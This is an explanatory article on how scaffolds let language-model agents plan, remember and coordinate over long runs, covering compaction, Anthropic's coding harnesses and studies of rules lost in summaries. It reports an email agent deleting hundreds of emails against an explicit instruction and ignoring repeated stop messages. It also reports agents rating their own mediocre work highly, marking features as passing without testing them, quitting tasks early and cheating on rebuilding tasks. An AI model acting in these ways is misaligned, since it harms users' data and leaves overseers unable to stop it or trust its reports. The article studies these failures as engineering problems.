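# Scaffolds for long-running AI agents: how systems built around a language model supply planning, lasting goals and coordination

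## What a language model lacks and what a scaffold adds

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. An AI agent combines such a model with software that calls it repeatedly, carries out the actions specified in its output, and adds the results to the next input. Engineers call this software a scaffold or, increasingly, a harness. In 2026 agents write large programs, handle email, run simulated businesses and search for mathematical proofs, sometimes for days and over thousands of calls. Each call is short, and no memory carries over from one call to the next. The scaffold therefore has to supply each call with whatever connects it to the rest of the work, such as the plan, the goal or the division of labour among several agents.

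### One call to a bare model

A bare model is the trained network without tools or stored state. Each call takes in text and returns text. The model reads and writes in tokens, units about the size of a short word, and its context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call. The window has to hold the output as well as the input, as *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explains. Many models in 2025 had windows of about 200,000 tokens, and several leading models now have windows of a million.

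The model keeps nothing from a call after it ends. A chat program seems to remember a conversation because it sends the whole conversation again with each new message, and Codex does the same. OpenAI also offers a setting that makes its server look up the earlier messages, but the server's software stores them, not the model. The model also has no clock, so the time between two calls makes no difference to the second unless somebody writes the date into its input. Codex has to add a short message with the current folder and the type of command shell, since the model has no other way to get this information.

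A language model outputs only text. If it writes a command to delete a file, nothing is deleted until a program runs that command. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, makes the same distinction between proposing an action and executing it.

### The agent loop

The smallest useful scaffold fits in about ten lines:

```
history = [instructions, tool descriptions, task]
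repeat at most 50 times:
    output = model(history)          # one call to the bare model
    append output to history
    if output requests no tool:
        return output                # stopping rule
    for each request in output:
        result = run(request)        # the scaffold acts here
        append result to history
    if history is near the window's limit:
        history = shorten(history)   # context management
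```

Suppose the task is to repair a shopping-cart program whose test for the total price fails. The first call to the model contains the instructions, the list of tools and the task. The model responds with requests to run the test and print the file with the pricing code. The scaffold does both and appends the results. They show that the test expected 90 but got 100, and that the code adds up the prices without subtracting the discount.

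The second call receives all of that as text. The model retains nothing from the first call, so it starts from the written record, as a colleague taking over the job would. Its output contains requests to change one line and rerun the test. The scaffold edits the file, runs the test and appends the passing result to the text. The third call returns a sentence saying that the total now includes the discount. Because this output contains no tool request, the loop ends.

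The history grows with every pass, and the scaffold sends all of it each time, so the total text sent rises roughly with the square of the number of steps. Bolin explains that Codex therefore leaves old text unchanged at the front of the input where it can, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation.

The loop as written also doesn't check whether the task is done. It stopped because the third output contained no request, and it did not use the test result. It would also have stopped if the model had botched the edit and then written the same cheerful sentence. The software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) writes in *Long-running Agents* that models that have to say whether they are finished say yes too often, which he counts among the standard failures of long runs.

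### The parts of a scaffold

Guo and colleagues define an agent as a model paired with its harness, and split the harness into six functions. The division below is similar and uses engineers' common terms.

| Part | What it does | In the shopping-cart task |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Puts instructions, tool descriptions and the task into the model's input | "Make the test pass", plus the project's coding rules |
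| Tools | Offer actions that the output can request and the scaffold can execute | Run a command, read a file, edit a file |
| Context management | Selects, trims or summarizes the history so that it fits the window | Removes the old listing of the pricing code after the edit |
| External memory | Keeps files, databases or logs outside the window for later calls to read | A progress file: "discount fixed, tax still wrong" |
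| Subagents | Work on part of the task in context windows of their own | One searches the project for other code that uses the total |
| Verifier | Judges the work by a test, a proof checker or a separate model | The full set of tests, which the scaffold runs itself |
| Stopping rule | Ends the loop | All tests pass, or the agent has used its 50 calls |

Scaffolds for real use also restrict what the tools may touch, and some actions wait for a person's approval.

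### What survives when the window fills

*Context engineering* (Isabella He, Anthropic, 2026) describes a research agent that had to compare eight organisms used to study ageing. It read eight review articles of about 41,000 tokens each, four at a time, and wrote a note after each batch. The run took five calls, and by the last one the input had reached 335,279 tokens, 96% of it article text. With a 200,000-token window, the run would have stopped after the third call because the service would have rejected the next request as too long. A scaffold can prevent this in several ways, which differ in what they preserve.

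The mildest way to free space in the model's context is to clear old tool results. For example, the scaffold can delete the text of an article but keep the record that the agent read it, so the agent can open the article again if it needs to.

Compaction goes further by having a model summarise the whole history, and the same session continues from the summary. The agent keeps its aims, its decisions and its main findings about the organisms. It loses exact wording, the order of events and every detail that looked unimportant at the time. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone. The summary changed this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the program broke when the agent complied. About 90% of the compaction failures in the paper's tests, which used two fairly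 small open models, came from omissions. Errors in a summary are hard to notice because every later step is consistent with it.

A context reset ends the session and starts a new one from a written handover. The research agent could stop after its first batch and hand over the task, the note on the first four organisms and the names of the four unread articles. That note added only about 2,200 tokens to the history, while the articles it was based on added 165,000. The new session starts with a nearly empty context window, without the earlier session's false starts. It also lacks any information the handover omits, unless the agent rereads the articles.

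External memory is storage that lets an agent continue its work after a reset. If the first session saves a note to a file saying that the killifish is the shortest-lived vertebrate, at four to six months, a session next week can read that note word for word. But the agent loses anything it never recorded, and a record helps only if a later call opens it. When *MEMENTO* (2026) tested agents on questions about whole books, GPT-5.5 had a note-taking tool but never wrote a note.

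Scaffolds increasingly combine these methods. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an experimental Codex mode in which the agent keeps notes across context windows and can search earlier windows for details missing from the notes.

### Context rot

A model's accuracy can fall as its input grows, well before the context window is full and even when the input still contains every fact the model needs. This is called context rot. In OpenAI's recent results for a retrieval test with eight hidden items, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on inputs of 512,000 to a million. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and 96.3% on the same ranges.

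Length may not be the main cause. A model weighs the parts of its input by a mechanism called attention, in which each piece of text gets a score and the pieces compete for a fixed total. If the needed fact has score s and the other pieces have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the fact's share is

share = exp(s) / (exp(s) + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

A fact with an attention score of 5 gets 96% of the model's attention when it competes with a thousand irrelevant pieces of text that score −5, but only 25% when it competes with three others that also score 5. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested this effect on small open models by hiding a code number in text of varying length. With neutral filler, one of the models still found the number at least 96% of the time at 32,000 tokens. Replacing the filler with statements of the same form, some of which gave a different number for the same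 item, reduced accuracy to between 11% and 21%. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the leading ones. The mechanism still matters for agents, because a long working history contains a lot of competing text, such as superseded versions of a file, abandoned guesses and error messages from bugs that have since been fixed.

A growing context often leads agents to give up. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four large open models difficult questions to research on the web. On the hardest set, Qwen3.5 ended 53% of its runs with no answer or with a wrong one it had marked as doubtful, typically with most of its context window unused. Prompting it to keep searching made almost no difference. Handing parts of the search to subagents, which returned only summaries, raised accuracy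 from 35% to 54%. Part of this gain came from more searching, since the agent also made more than twice as many tool calls.

Other results are milder. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) padded a set of abstract puzzles with other, unsolved puzzles until the input grew from 99,000 to 790,000 tokens. GPT-5.5's score fell only from 44.2% to 42.0%, a difference that could be chance. The severity of context rot therefore varies, and the newest models show little of it in plain retrieval. The size of the context window, by contrast, is a hard limit, and a request that exceeds it fails.

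### Why long work depends on the scaffold

The material needed for a long plan can exceed the model's context window. A million-token window holds about 24 articles from the ageing study, at 41,000 tokens each, and a large software project or a week of correspondence can contain far more text than that. Something outside the model has to store the plan and the results so far, and select what to include in the next call to the model.

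A scaffold has to record the goal and keep supplying it to the model. Training gives a model general habits, but the current task exists only as text in the input. If that text drops out, the next call proceeds without it and without any warning. Osmani describes a slower loss, in which the original goal goes through one summary after another and loses some of its meaning each time. If each summary had a 98% chance of preserving a given instruction, the instruction would have about a 36% chance of surviving fifty of them. Where the scaffold stores an instruction therefore affects whether it survives. Codex sends its standing instructions in a separate field of each request, and compaction replaces only the field that contains the conversation. Compaction can still lose an instruction that the user typed halfway through the conversation.

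Two copies of a language model have the same general knowledge from training, but neither has any information about what the other did a minute ago unless something passes it along. To work on the same program, they need a shared file, a message or a third agent that reads both their reports. The same is true of two calls an hour apart in a single agent's work, so memory and coordination are much the same engineering problem.

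### What is impossible without a scaffold, and what only goes better

A bare model cannot run a test, keep a fact after a call ends, take in more than its window holds or detect that a week has passed. A more capable model has the same limits, because they follow from how a call works. Overcoming them requires something outside the model, but it can be simple. A person who pastes code into a chat window, runs the answer and pastes back the error message is doing the scaffold's job by hand. Osmani describes a long-running agent called the Ralph loop that is little more than a short script and a few text files. The script picks the next unfinished task from a list, calls the agent, runs the tests, records what happened and starts over.

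Most other features of a scaffold only make success more likely. Given the pricing code and the error message, a good model may well write the correct line in a single call, without a loop. Whether a feature helps depends on how engineers build it, and the evidence on shortening the history is mixed. *You don't need long context* (2026) limited agents to small windows with frequent compaction on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol matched or beat the baseline at every setting, and Claude Opus 4.5 did worse only at the tightest limit, 16,000 tokens. In a study of business decisions, however, *How Fast Do Agents Rot* (2026) found that success fell faster with the number of steps when the scaffold compressed the context than when it left the history alone. That paper warns against crude truncation, so the results may differ mainly because of what the shortened histories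 still contained.

Even a very strong model's performance can depend on how the scaffold carries information forward. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles when the scaffold carried forward only the notes the model selected, and 99.9% when the scaffold preserved the model's earlier reasoning and compacted long histories.

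### From ReAct to the coding agents

The loop dates from 2022, when Shunyu Yao and colleagues published ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions such as a search, and reads each result before it continues. In March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, which ran GPT-4 in a similar loop to pursue a goal the user typed in once. It drew enormous attention, but it often repeated steps without making progress. Coding suited agents better, partly because they could run tests to check whether a change worked. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex that April. Over the following year scaffolds became products themselves, and by the end of April 2026 both Anthropic and Google were selling hosted systems that keep an agent's log, files and memory for runs lasting days.

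## Building an application over many sessions: Anthropic's coding scaffolds

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has publicly described how its engineers built, extended and then partly dismantled a scaffold for writing whole web applications. The account begins in November 2025 and covers several generations of Claude, so it gives an unusually direct view of which parts the scaffold needed and for how long.

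### The feature list and the progress file

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) opens with a failed attempt to build an application from only a short request, such as "build a clone of claude.ai", the company's chat website. The engineers ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Agent SDK, a general-purpose scaffold that Anthropic offers to developers. The scaffold compacted the history whenever the context window filled, so the agent could in principle have worked indefinitely, but it still did not produce an application fit for real use.

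Early in a project, the agent tended to attempt the whole application at once. Its context window then filled in the middle of a feature, and the next session began with half-written code and no notes. The agent had to guess what had happened and spent much of that session getting the basic application to run again. Compaction did not prevent this, because the summaries did not always contain clear instructions. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see a good deal of working code and declare the job finished. Agents also marked individual features as complete without testing them thoroughly enough to know whether they worked.

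Anthropic compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. Its remedy was to keep better written records. The first session, which Anthropic calls the initializer agent, gets its own prompt and expands the request into a list of everything the finished application should do. For the claude.ai clone, the list had more than 200 features. The entry for the "New Chat" button has a one-line description, five steps for checking the button in the running application, and a "passes" field, which is initially set to false for every feature. The initializer also writes a script that starts the application, creates a progress file for later sessions to read and extend, and saves the first version of the code in git, a version-control program that can restore any saved version.

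Every later session follows the same routine. The agent checks which folder it is in, reads the progress file and the recent git history, and picks the most important feature that still fails. It starts the application and runs a basic test, which for the clone meant opening a chat, sending a message and getting a reply. If the previous session left something broken, the agent fixes it first. Then it builds its one feature, tests it, changes the feature's entry to passing, saves the code in git with a description and adds a summary to the progress file.

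The list helps prevent both of the main failures. An agent that builds one feature at a time is less likely to run out of context halfway, and an agent that opens a file with 150 failing entries has written evidence that the job is not done. Each session also reads the goal from the same file, so the goal no longer has to be passed along through a chain of summaries. The progress file can keep later sessions from repeating mistakes. In its advice on scientific computing, Anthropic calls failed approaches the most important thing to record, because later sessions otherwise retry them.

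Most of this depended on instructions that the scaffold did not enforce. One instruction was to change only the pass field in the list. The engineers stored the list as JSON, a strict data format, because the model was less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text, but an agent could still do so. The two "agents" were the same model with the same tools and standing instructions, and differed only in the first message they received.

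Testing remained the weak point. Claude checked its code with unit tests, which run small pieces of a program separately, and sometimes missed that a feature failed in use. Anthropic reports that results improved dramatically once the agent had a tool for operating a browser and instructions to test as a human user would, but it gives no figures. The agent still missed some bugs, partly because the tool could not show the browser's own pop-up alerts, and features that relied on those alerts tended to have more bugs. The agent that built a feature also still decided whether it passed.

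### Why builders overrate their work

Rajasekaran (2026), an Anthropic engineer, took up that last problem the following March in *Harness design for long-running application development*. Rajasekaran reports that agents asked to grade their own work praised it confidently even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test gives a clear pass or fail.

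The input to the grading call is probably part of the explanation. When a builder grades its own work, that input contains its whole working history, including its justification for each step, and a model's output tends to stay consistent with the text before it. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two of Rajasekaran's colleagues, described the experiments in a talk, *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*. Their team had tried showing the builder's working record to a separate evaluator but preferred to withhold it, because the builder's mistaken confidence could carry over to the evaluator.

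Rajasekaran took the idea of two opposed roles from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images, another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves through training against the other. His scaffold involved no such training, and the evaluator influenced the builder, which he calls the generator, only through written criticism.

He first tried the arrangement on web page design. Both agents received four criteria: coherence, originality, technical execution and usability. The first two counted most, because Claude already did well on the others. In each round, the evaluator opened the page in a browser, took screenshots, scored it and wrote a critique, and the generator then revised the page. Runs lasted 5 to 15 rounds. In one run, the generator had produced a polished but conventional site for a Dutch art museum by the ninth round. In the tenth, it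 discarded that design and built a three-dimensional gallery with pictures on the walls and doorways between the rooms.

The scores rose over the rounds and then levelled off, although Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the final one. Pages from the first round, before any criticism, were clearly better than pages from a plain prompt, so some of the gain came from giving the generator the criteria, which does not require a second agent.

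The separate evaluator was still too lenient, since it was a language model and tended to grade another model's output generously. When Rajasekaran moved on to building full applications, early versions of the evaluator tested superficially, and when they found real bugs, they classed them as minor and approved the work. He read the logs for judgments he disagreed with and rewrote the prompt, repeating this several times before the grading seemed reasonable to him. He found this far easier than making a generator critical of its own work. The tuned evaluator still missed small layout faults and bugs in deeply nested features. The process also fitted the evaluator to Rajasekaran's own judgment, and he later judged the finished applications himself.

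### One sprint, step by step

The scaffold for complete applications added a third agent, the planner, which expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. Rajasekaran told it to be ambitious about what the product should do but to leave the technical details open, because an early technical mistake would affect everything built on it. The November scaffold had run into this problem. According to Prabaker and Wilson, its list of hundreds of features could force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions.

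The generator then works through the specification in sprints, the software industry's term for short periods of work on one part of a product. The agents take turns and communicate through files. In the main example, a program for making retro video games, one sprint covered the level editor, where the user lays out the ground, walls and characters of a game. A sprint runs as follows:

1. The generator picks the next feature and writes a file that proposes what it will build and how to check the result.
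2. The evaluator reads the proposal and objects to weak tests, missing edge cases or excessive scope. The two exchange files until they agree on a "sprint contract", the list of conditions that define "done". The contract for the level editor had 27.
3. The generator writes the code, reviews its own work and hands it over.
4. The evaluator opens the running application in a browser and goes through the conditions, clicking and typing as a user would. It also checks the server's responses and the contents of the database.
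5. The evaluator grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed minimum, the sprint fails and the generator receives a detailed account of what went wrong.

One condition was that dragging the mouse should fill a rectangle with tiles, the small squares that make up a level. The evaluator found that the tool placed tiles only at the start and end of the drag. The code for filling the area existed, but it did not run properly when the user released the mouse button. The evaluator also found that a request to reorder the frames of an animation returned an error, because the server read the word "reorder" as a frame number. Prabaker and Wilson say the unit tests had not caught that bug. The generator could use reports this specific to make repairs without further investigation.

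Agreeing on the conditions first also kept the generator from fitting the definition of "done" to whatever it had built. The scaffold regularly put the original specification back into both agents' sessions so that their agreements could not gradually lead to a different product. But both agents ran on the same model and could miss the same problems. The finished game maker did not make clear that users had to create characters and objects before they could fill a level, and neither did the version a single agent built without the scaffold. Rajasekaran attributes this to the model's weak sense of how people use products.

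### The game maker: $9 against $200

Rajasekaran gave the same one-sentence request for a game maker to a single agent and to the full scaffold, both using Opus 4.5. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full scaffold took six hours and cost $200. The scaffold's planner expanded the request into 16 features, including sound effects and an assistant that designs levels on request, and spread them over ten sprints.

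The single agent's program looked plausible until Rajasekaran tried to play a game. The characters appeared on the screen, but nothing responded to the keyboard, because the code that defined the characters had no working connection to the code that ran the game. The scaffold's version had better editors and a more consistent design. Its games were playable, though his character sank into a platform after landing on it and got stuck at a wall too high to jump.

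The finding that a game ignored the keyboard does not depend on blind grading. But Rajasekaran knew which version came from his own scaffold, which could have biased his judgments of polish and design. The larger weakness is that he reports only one run of each set-up. If each had a 50% chance of producing a playable game, there would still be a one-in-four chance that only the scaffold's game would be playable.

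The budgets also differed by a factor of 22. For $200, Rajasekaran could have run the single agent 22 times and kept the best result, or had it keep testing and repairing for six hours. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the three roles rather than the extra work. Prabaker and Wilson call the six-hour run an expensive experiment and consider the complete design mainly suited to new projects. They name no production tool that the scaffold has built from start to finish.

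### Context anxiety and the end of the resets

Rajasekaran argues that every part of a scaffold reflects an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and that a new model can make that assumption false. The context reset was the first part to be removed.

The resets had been used to address a problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The model could track how much of its context window it had used, and it began to wrap up its work too early as it approached the apparent limit. Engineers called this context anxiety. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, which covers a smaller model with the same ability, notes that training tasks had begun to reach the window's limit more often.

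The best outside description of this behaviour is *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Its engineers saw the model take shortcuts or leave tasks incomplete with plenty of room left in its context window. The model's estimates of the remaining space were very precise but consistently too low. An instruction at the start of the prompt was not enough to prevent the early finishes, so the engineers repeated it at the end. They also enabled a million-token window but used only 200,000 tokens of it, and the model then worked normally. This suggests that the behaviour depended on how much room there appeared to be.

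Sonnet 4.5 also wrote notes for itself without being asked, and Cognition tried relying on them in place of its own memory system. Performance fell because the notes left out important task details. A progress file therefore works better when the scaffold specifies what to record.

Compaction was not enough to cure context anxiety, and Rajasekaran calls resets essential for Sonnet 4.5, although they made each run slower and more complicated. The behaviour largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". The March scaffold therefore ran each build as one continuous session with compaction. Compaction had not been enough for Opus 4.5 in November, but the March scaffold also gave the model a specification, sprints and an evaluator, so it still had a written record without the resets.

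Anthropic's engineers disagree about when context anxiety disappeared. Prabaker and Wilson say it was present in Opus 4.5 and gone in Opus 4.6, one model later than Rajasekaran does. These accounts are engineers' impressions, and there are no published measurements of how often the behaviour occurred.

The problem has not entirely disappeared in 2026. *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's guide to a model released that June, advises developers not to show the model how many tokens it has left. If they must show the count, it advises them to add that the model has plenty of room and should not stop because of it. The effect on real work seems much smaller than before. *Working at the frontier*, an Anthropic customer story and therefore not a neutral source, reports that Cognition trusts the same model to work through the night.

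### Removing the sprints

Rajasekaran first tried to simplify the rest of the scaffold by removing many parts at once, but he could not match the earlier results or tell which missing parts had mattered. He then removed one part at a time. He started with the sprints because Anthropic had by then released Opus 4.6, which planned more carefully and found information in long inputs more reliably. The generator now built the whole application in one stretch, and the evaluator tested it only at the end.

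He tried this version on a request for a full music production program that runs in a browser. The costs show where the work went:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 min | $4.06 |
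| Total | 3 h 50 min | $124.70 |

The generator worked coherently for over two hours without sprints, but parts of the application it built only looked finished. The evaluator praised the design but reported that users could not move sound clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. The specification had asked for both features. After the second build, the record button still switched on and off without recording anything, and users could not split a clip or resize it by dragging its edge.

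The three evaluations cost $10.39, or 8% of the total. The repairs that followed cost another $42.77, so checking and correcting together made up 43% of the total. The final program had a working mixer and arrangement view. Rajasekaran produced a short piece of music by typing requests to its built-in agent, but the piece was poor. Claude could operate the controls but could not hear the result, so the evaluator could not judge the sound.

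Rajasekaran also kept the planner, because without it the generator started coding before it had worked out a specification, and the application ended up with fewer features. With Opus 4.5, the evaluator caught important faults throughout the build, because the applications were at the edge of what the generator could do alone. Opus 4.6 handled many of the same tasks reliably. Rajasekaran found the evaluator an unnecessary expense for those tasks, but still worth its cost for the harder parts of a build.

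This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. The model changed along with the scaffold, and the two published runs built different programs, so the fall in cost from $200 to about $125 does not measure what removing the sprints saved. Removing one part at a time can also mislead when two parts prevent the same failure. The sprints may have seemed unnecessary partly because the evaluator still caught missing features and had the generator build them.

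Anthropic has continued to remove parts of its scaffolds. In July 2026, *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reported that Anthropic had deleted more than 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Many of the deleted rules had guarded against older models' mistakes and sometimes conflicted with what users asked for. According to *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's general guide for developers, Claude Opus 5 checks its work well unprompted, and old reminders to do so make it waste time on excessive checks. Prabaker and Wilson describe a cycle in which engineers use the scaffold to compensate for a model's weakness, train the next model to overcome it, and then remove the compensation.

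The November 2025 practice of keeping written records has lasted longer. The same guide still recommends a special prompt for the first context window, a structured list of tests, a progress file, a start-up script and git. It also suggests that a fresh window can be better than compaction, because the latest models are very good at working out a project's state from its files. A software developer writing on slhck.info (2026) likewise prefers written handovers and keeps each session's context small, even with the newest models. Better models thus removed one reason for context resets, which was that earlier models rushed to finish, but they also made resets more practical for ordinary work.

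## An instruction lost in a summary: the OpenClaw inbox deletion

Anthropic's coding scaffolds kept the goal in a file that was read in every session. In February 2026, a safety researcher gave an email agent an important instruction only in conversation, and the agent deleted hundreds of her emails despite it. She said the instruction was lost during compaction, when a summary that omitted it replaced the conversation. Researchers have since measured how often summaries omit instructions and what agents do afterwards.

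### The deletions

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and can operate email, calendars and other programs. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using it at the time of the incident, which she described on X on 23 February in posts and a screenshot. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced them on his blog.

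She had used the agent for weeks without trouble on a small test inbox she called her toy inbox before she turned to her real one. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts. She asked it to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", and added "don't action until I tell you to".

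The screenshot shows the agent running commands to search the inbox and delete mail in bulk. A comment in one command describes a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of emails to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the commands continued. She could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini running it and killed its processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails. Afterwards the agent acknowledged that it had broken her instruction and saved a new rule to its memory that it must show the plan and get explicit approval first.

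Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. She was unsure of part of this account. Before the incident she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and she thought she might have missed one. The archiving job may also have contributed, if the summary merged a task where the agent was free to act with one where it was not.

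The stop messages were new, so compaction does not explain why they failed. OpenClaw may have held them back until the running work finished, or the model may have received them and carried on.

### How OpenClaw keeps an agent going

OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, runs continuously and can call the model in response to a user's message. It also calls the model at regular intervals, which OpenClaw refers to as a heartbeat, and at the times of any scheduled jobs.

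OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive* explains that each conversation has a transcript on disk. The Gateway records messages and tool calls there and uses the transcript to rebuild the model's input for later turns. The agent also has a folder of text files, including AGENTS.md for working rules and MEMORY.md for facts and decisions that should last. The scaffold reloads these files at the start of each session and places them before the conversation. Other notes go into a separate file for each day. OpenClaw's *Memory* (2026), a documentation page from the month before the incident, warned that the model remembers only what is on disk.

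When OpenClaw compacts a conversation, it keeps roughly the last 20,000 tokens unchanged. The older messages remain on disk, but later calls receive only their summary. According to *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, a guide by OpenClaw maintainer VelvetShark, the rule files survive because the scaffold reads them from disk rather than from the conversation.

An instruction typed only in chat has no such protection. The toy inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction, so every call contained Yue's exact words. Weeks of success there showed that the model followed the instruction when it was in the input, but not that it would still be there after a summary. In the large inbox, email listings filled the window, and the instruction was older than all of them. If Yue had put the same sentence in AGENTS.md, every call would have included it.

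A chat instruction can also disappear without compaction. By default, OpenClaw starts a new session with the first message after 4 a.m., and scheduled jobs can run in their own sessions, which never contained the instruction.

OpenClaw has a safeguard, a silent turn before compaction in which the model can save important information to files. With a 200,000-token window and default settings, this "memory flush" runs once the input passes 176,000 tokens. But if the input is at 170,000 tokens and the next tool call returns 35,000 tokens of email, the input passes both the flush point and the window's limit in one step. The model's provider then rejects the request, and the scaffold compacts immediately without a flush. VelvetShark recommends a larger reserve for this reason. Even when the flush runs, the model chooses what to save and may leave out a rule about one inbox.

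### Testing the explanation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created the incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, tools to list, read and delete emails, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The scaffold compacted the history at 100,000 tokens, using a summary prompt chosen to match the incident. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletions. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted emails after compaction in 30 of them.

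The summary kept the rule in only 25 sessions and lost it in the other 75. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%). The experiment shows that compaction can cause what Yue saw, but not that it did so in her case.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models from different developers on nine tasks. Each task had a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No model broke a rule that was still in its input. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. For 81 of the compacted runs, three other models judged whether the rule had survived compaction. The agents broke the rule in none of the 18 runs where it had survived and in 40% of the 63 where it had not.

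Chen then swapped summaries between models. On a subset of the tasks, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's, so its good record came mainly from how it wrote summaries. GLM-5.1 did not break the rule when it had a long, uncompacted history, so length was not the cause. When a summary omitted the rule, GLM-5.1 broke it 60% of the time, and the violations stopped when Chen put the rule back.

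The effect also depended on the kind of rule. After compaction, violations of ordinary company rules, such as a spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing personal data, rose by 6. Models learn the general norms in training, so they don't need the input to state them. Yue's instruction was more like a company rule, because deleting old email is normally harmless and only her instruction made it wrong.

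Chen's rates of rule loss are probably higher than those in normal use, because the experiment forced the summaries to be very short. When Chen varied the word limit, 88% of rules survived in summaries of up to 300 words and 23% in summaries of up to 15.

### Why task scores hide the loss

An agent can lose its rules and still score well on a benchmark. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in a single open-source scaffold, OpenCode. The agents had to reproduce machine-learning papers, rebuild command-line programs from scratch and train small language models. The study compared five compaction methods, triggered at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The two GPT models went through an average of 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and two or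 fewer at the highest.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest model, scored about 0.60 on reproducing papers with late compaction and 0.38 with early compaction, but its score for rebuilding programs hardly changed. Gemini rarely needed compaction, so its results are weak evidence of how compaction affects scores. No method beat the standard one, in which the model summarises its own work. The study covered only a few tasks with two runs of each set-up, so it could have missed small effects.

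The rules fared much worse than the scores. The program-rebuilding tasks prohibited agents from copying the original program, using the internet or deriving the new program from the original. These three rules appeared only in the first message. Although the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule cannot return once it has been omitted. Summaries by Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51 rules on average, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Some agents cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so the missing rules cannot have been the initial cause.

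Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code. A language model extracted 269 requirements from the users' messages, and another judged whether the next summary preserved each one. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about features, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The study did not measure whether the agents went on to break the lost instructions.

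Overall, the summaries kept 81% of these requirements, while those in Wang and colleagues' main tests kept only 17%. Those tests were harder because they used mostly fairly small open models and placed each rule in the first message of a history of about 100,000 tokens. Some of these histories were many separate conversations joined together. The 17% is therefore a poor estimate for a leading coding agent. But even in the real sessions, more than a third of the instructions to leave something alone disappeared at a single compaction.

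Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include the rules. Requirements about features also leave traces in the agent's files. A half-built login page shows that the user wanted one, but nothing in the code shows that the user asked the agent not to touch the payment system. Most benchmarks check only the finished product, so an agent that has lost such a rule can still get full marks.

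### What no short summary can hold

Some loss is unavoidable however good the summariser is. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, proved this by comparing compaction to a note passed from one person to another. Alice knows the whole history and must write a note of limited length before any question is asked. Bob then gets the question and must answer it from the note alone. The shortest note that lets Bob answer with a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest summary that lets an agent do so. Long-standing results in computer science on how short such notes can be therefore apply to compaction.

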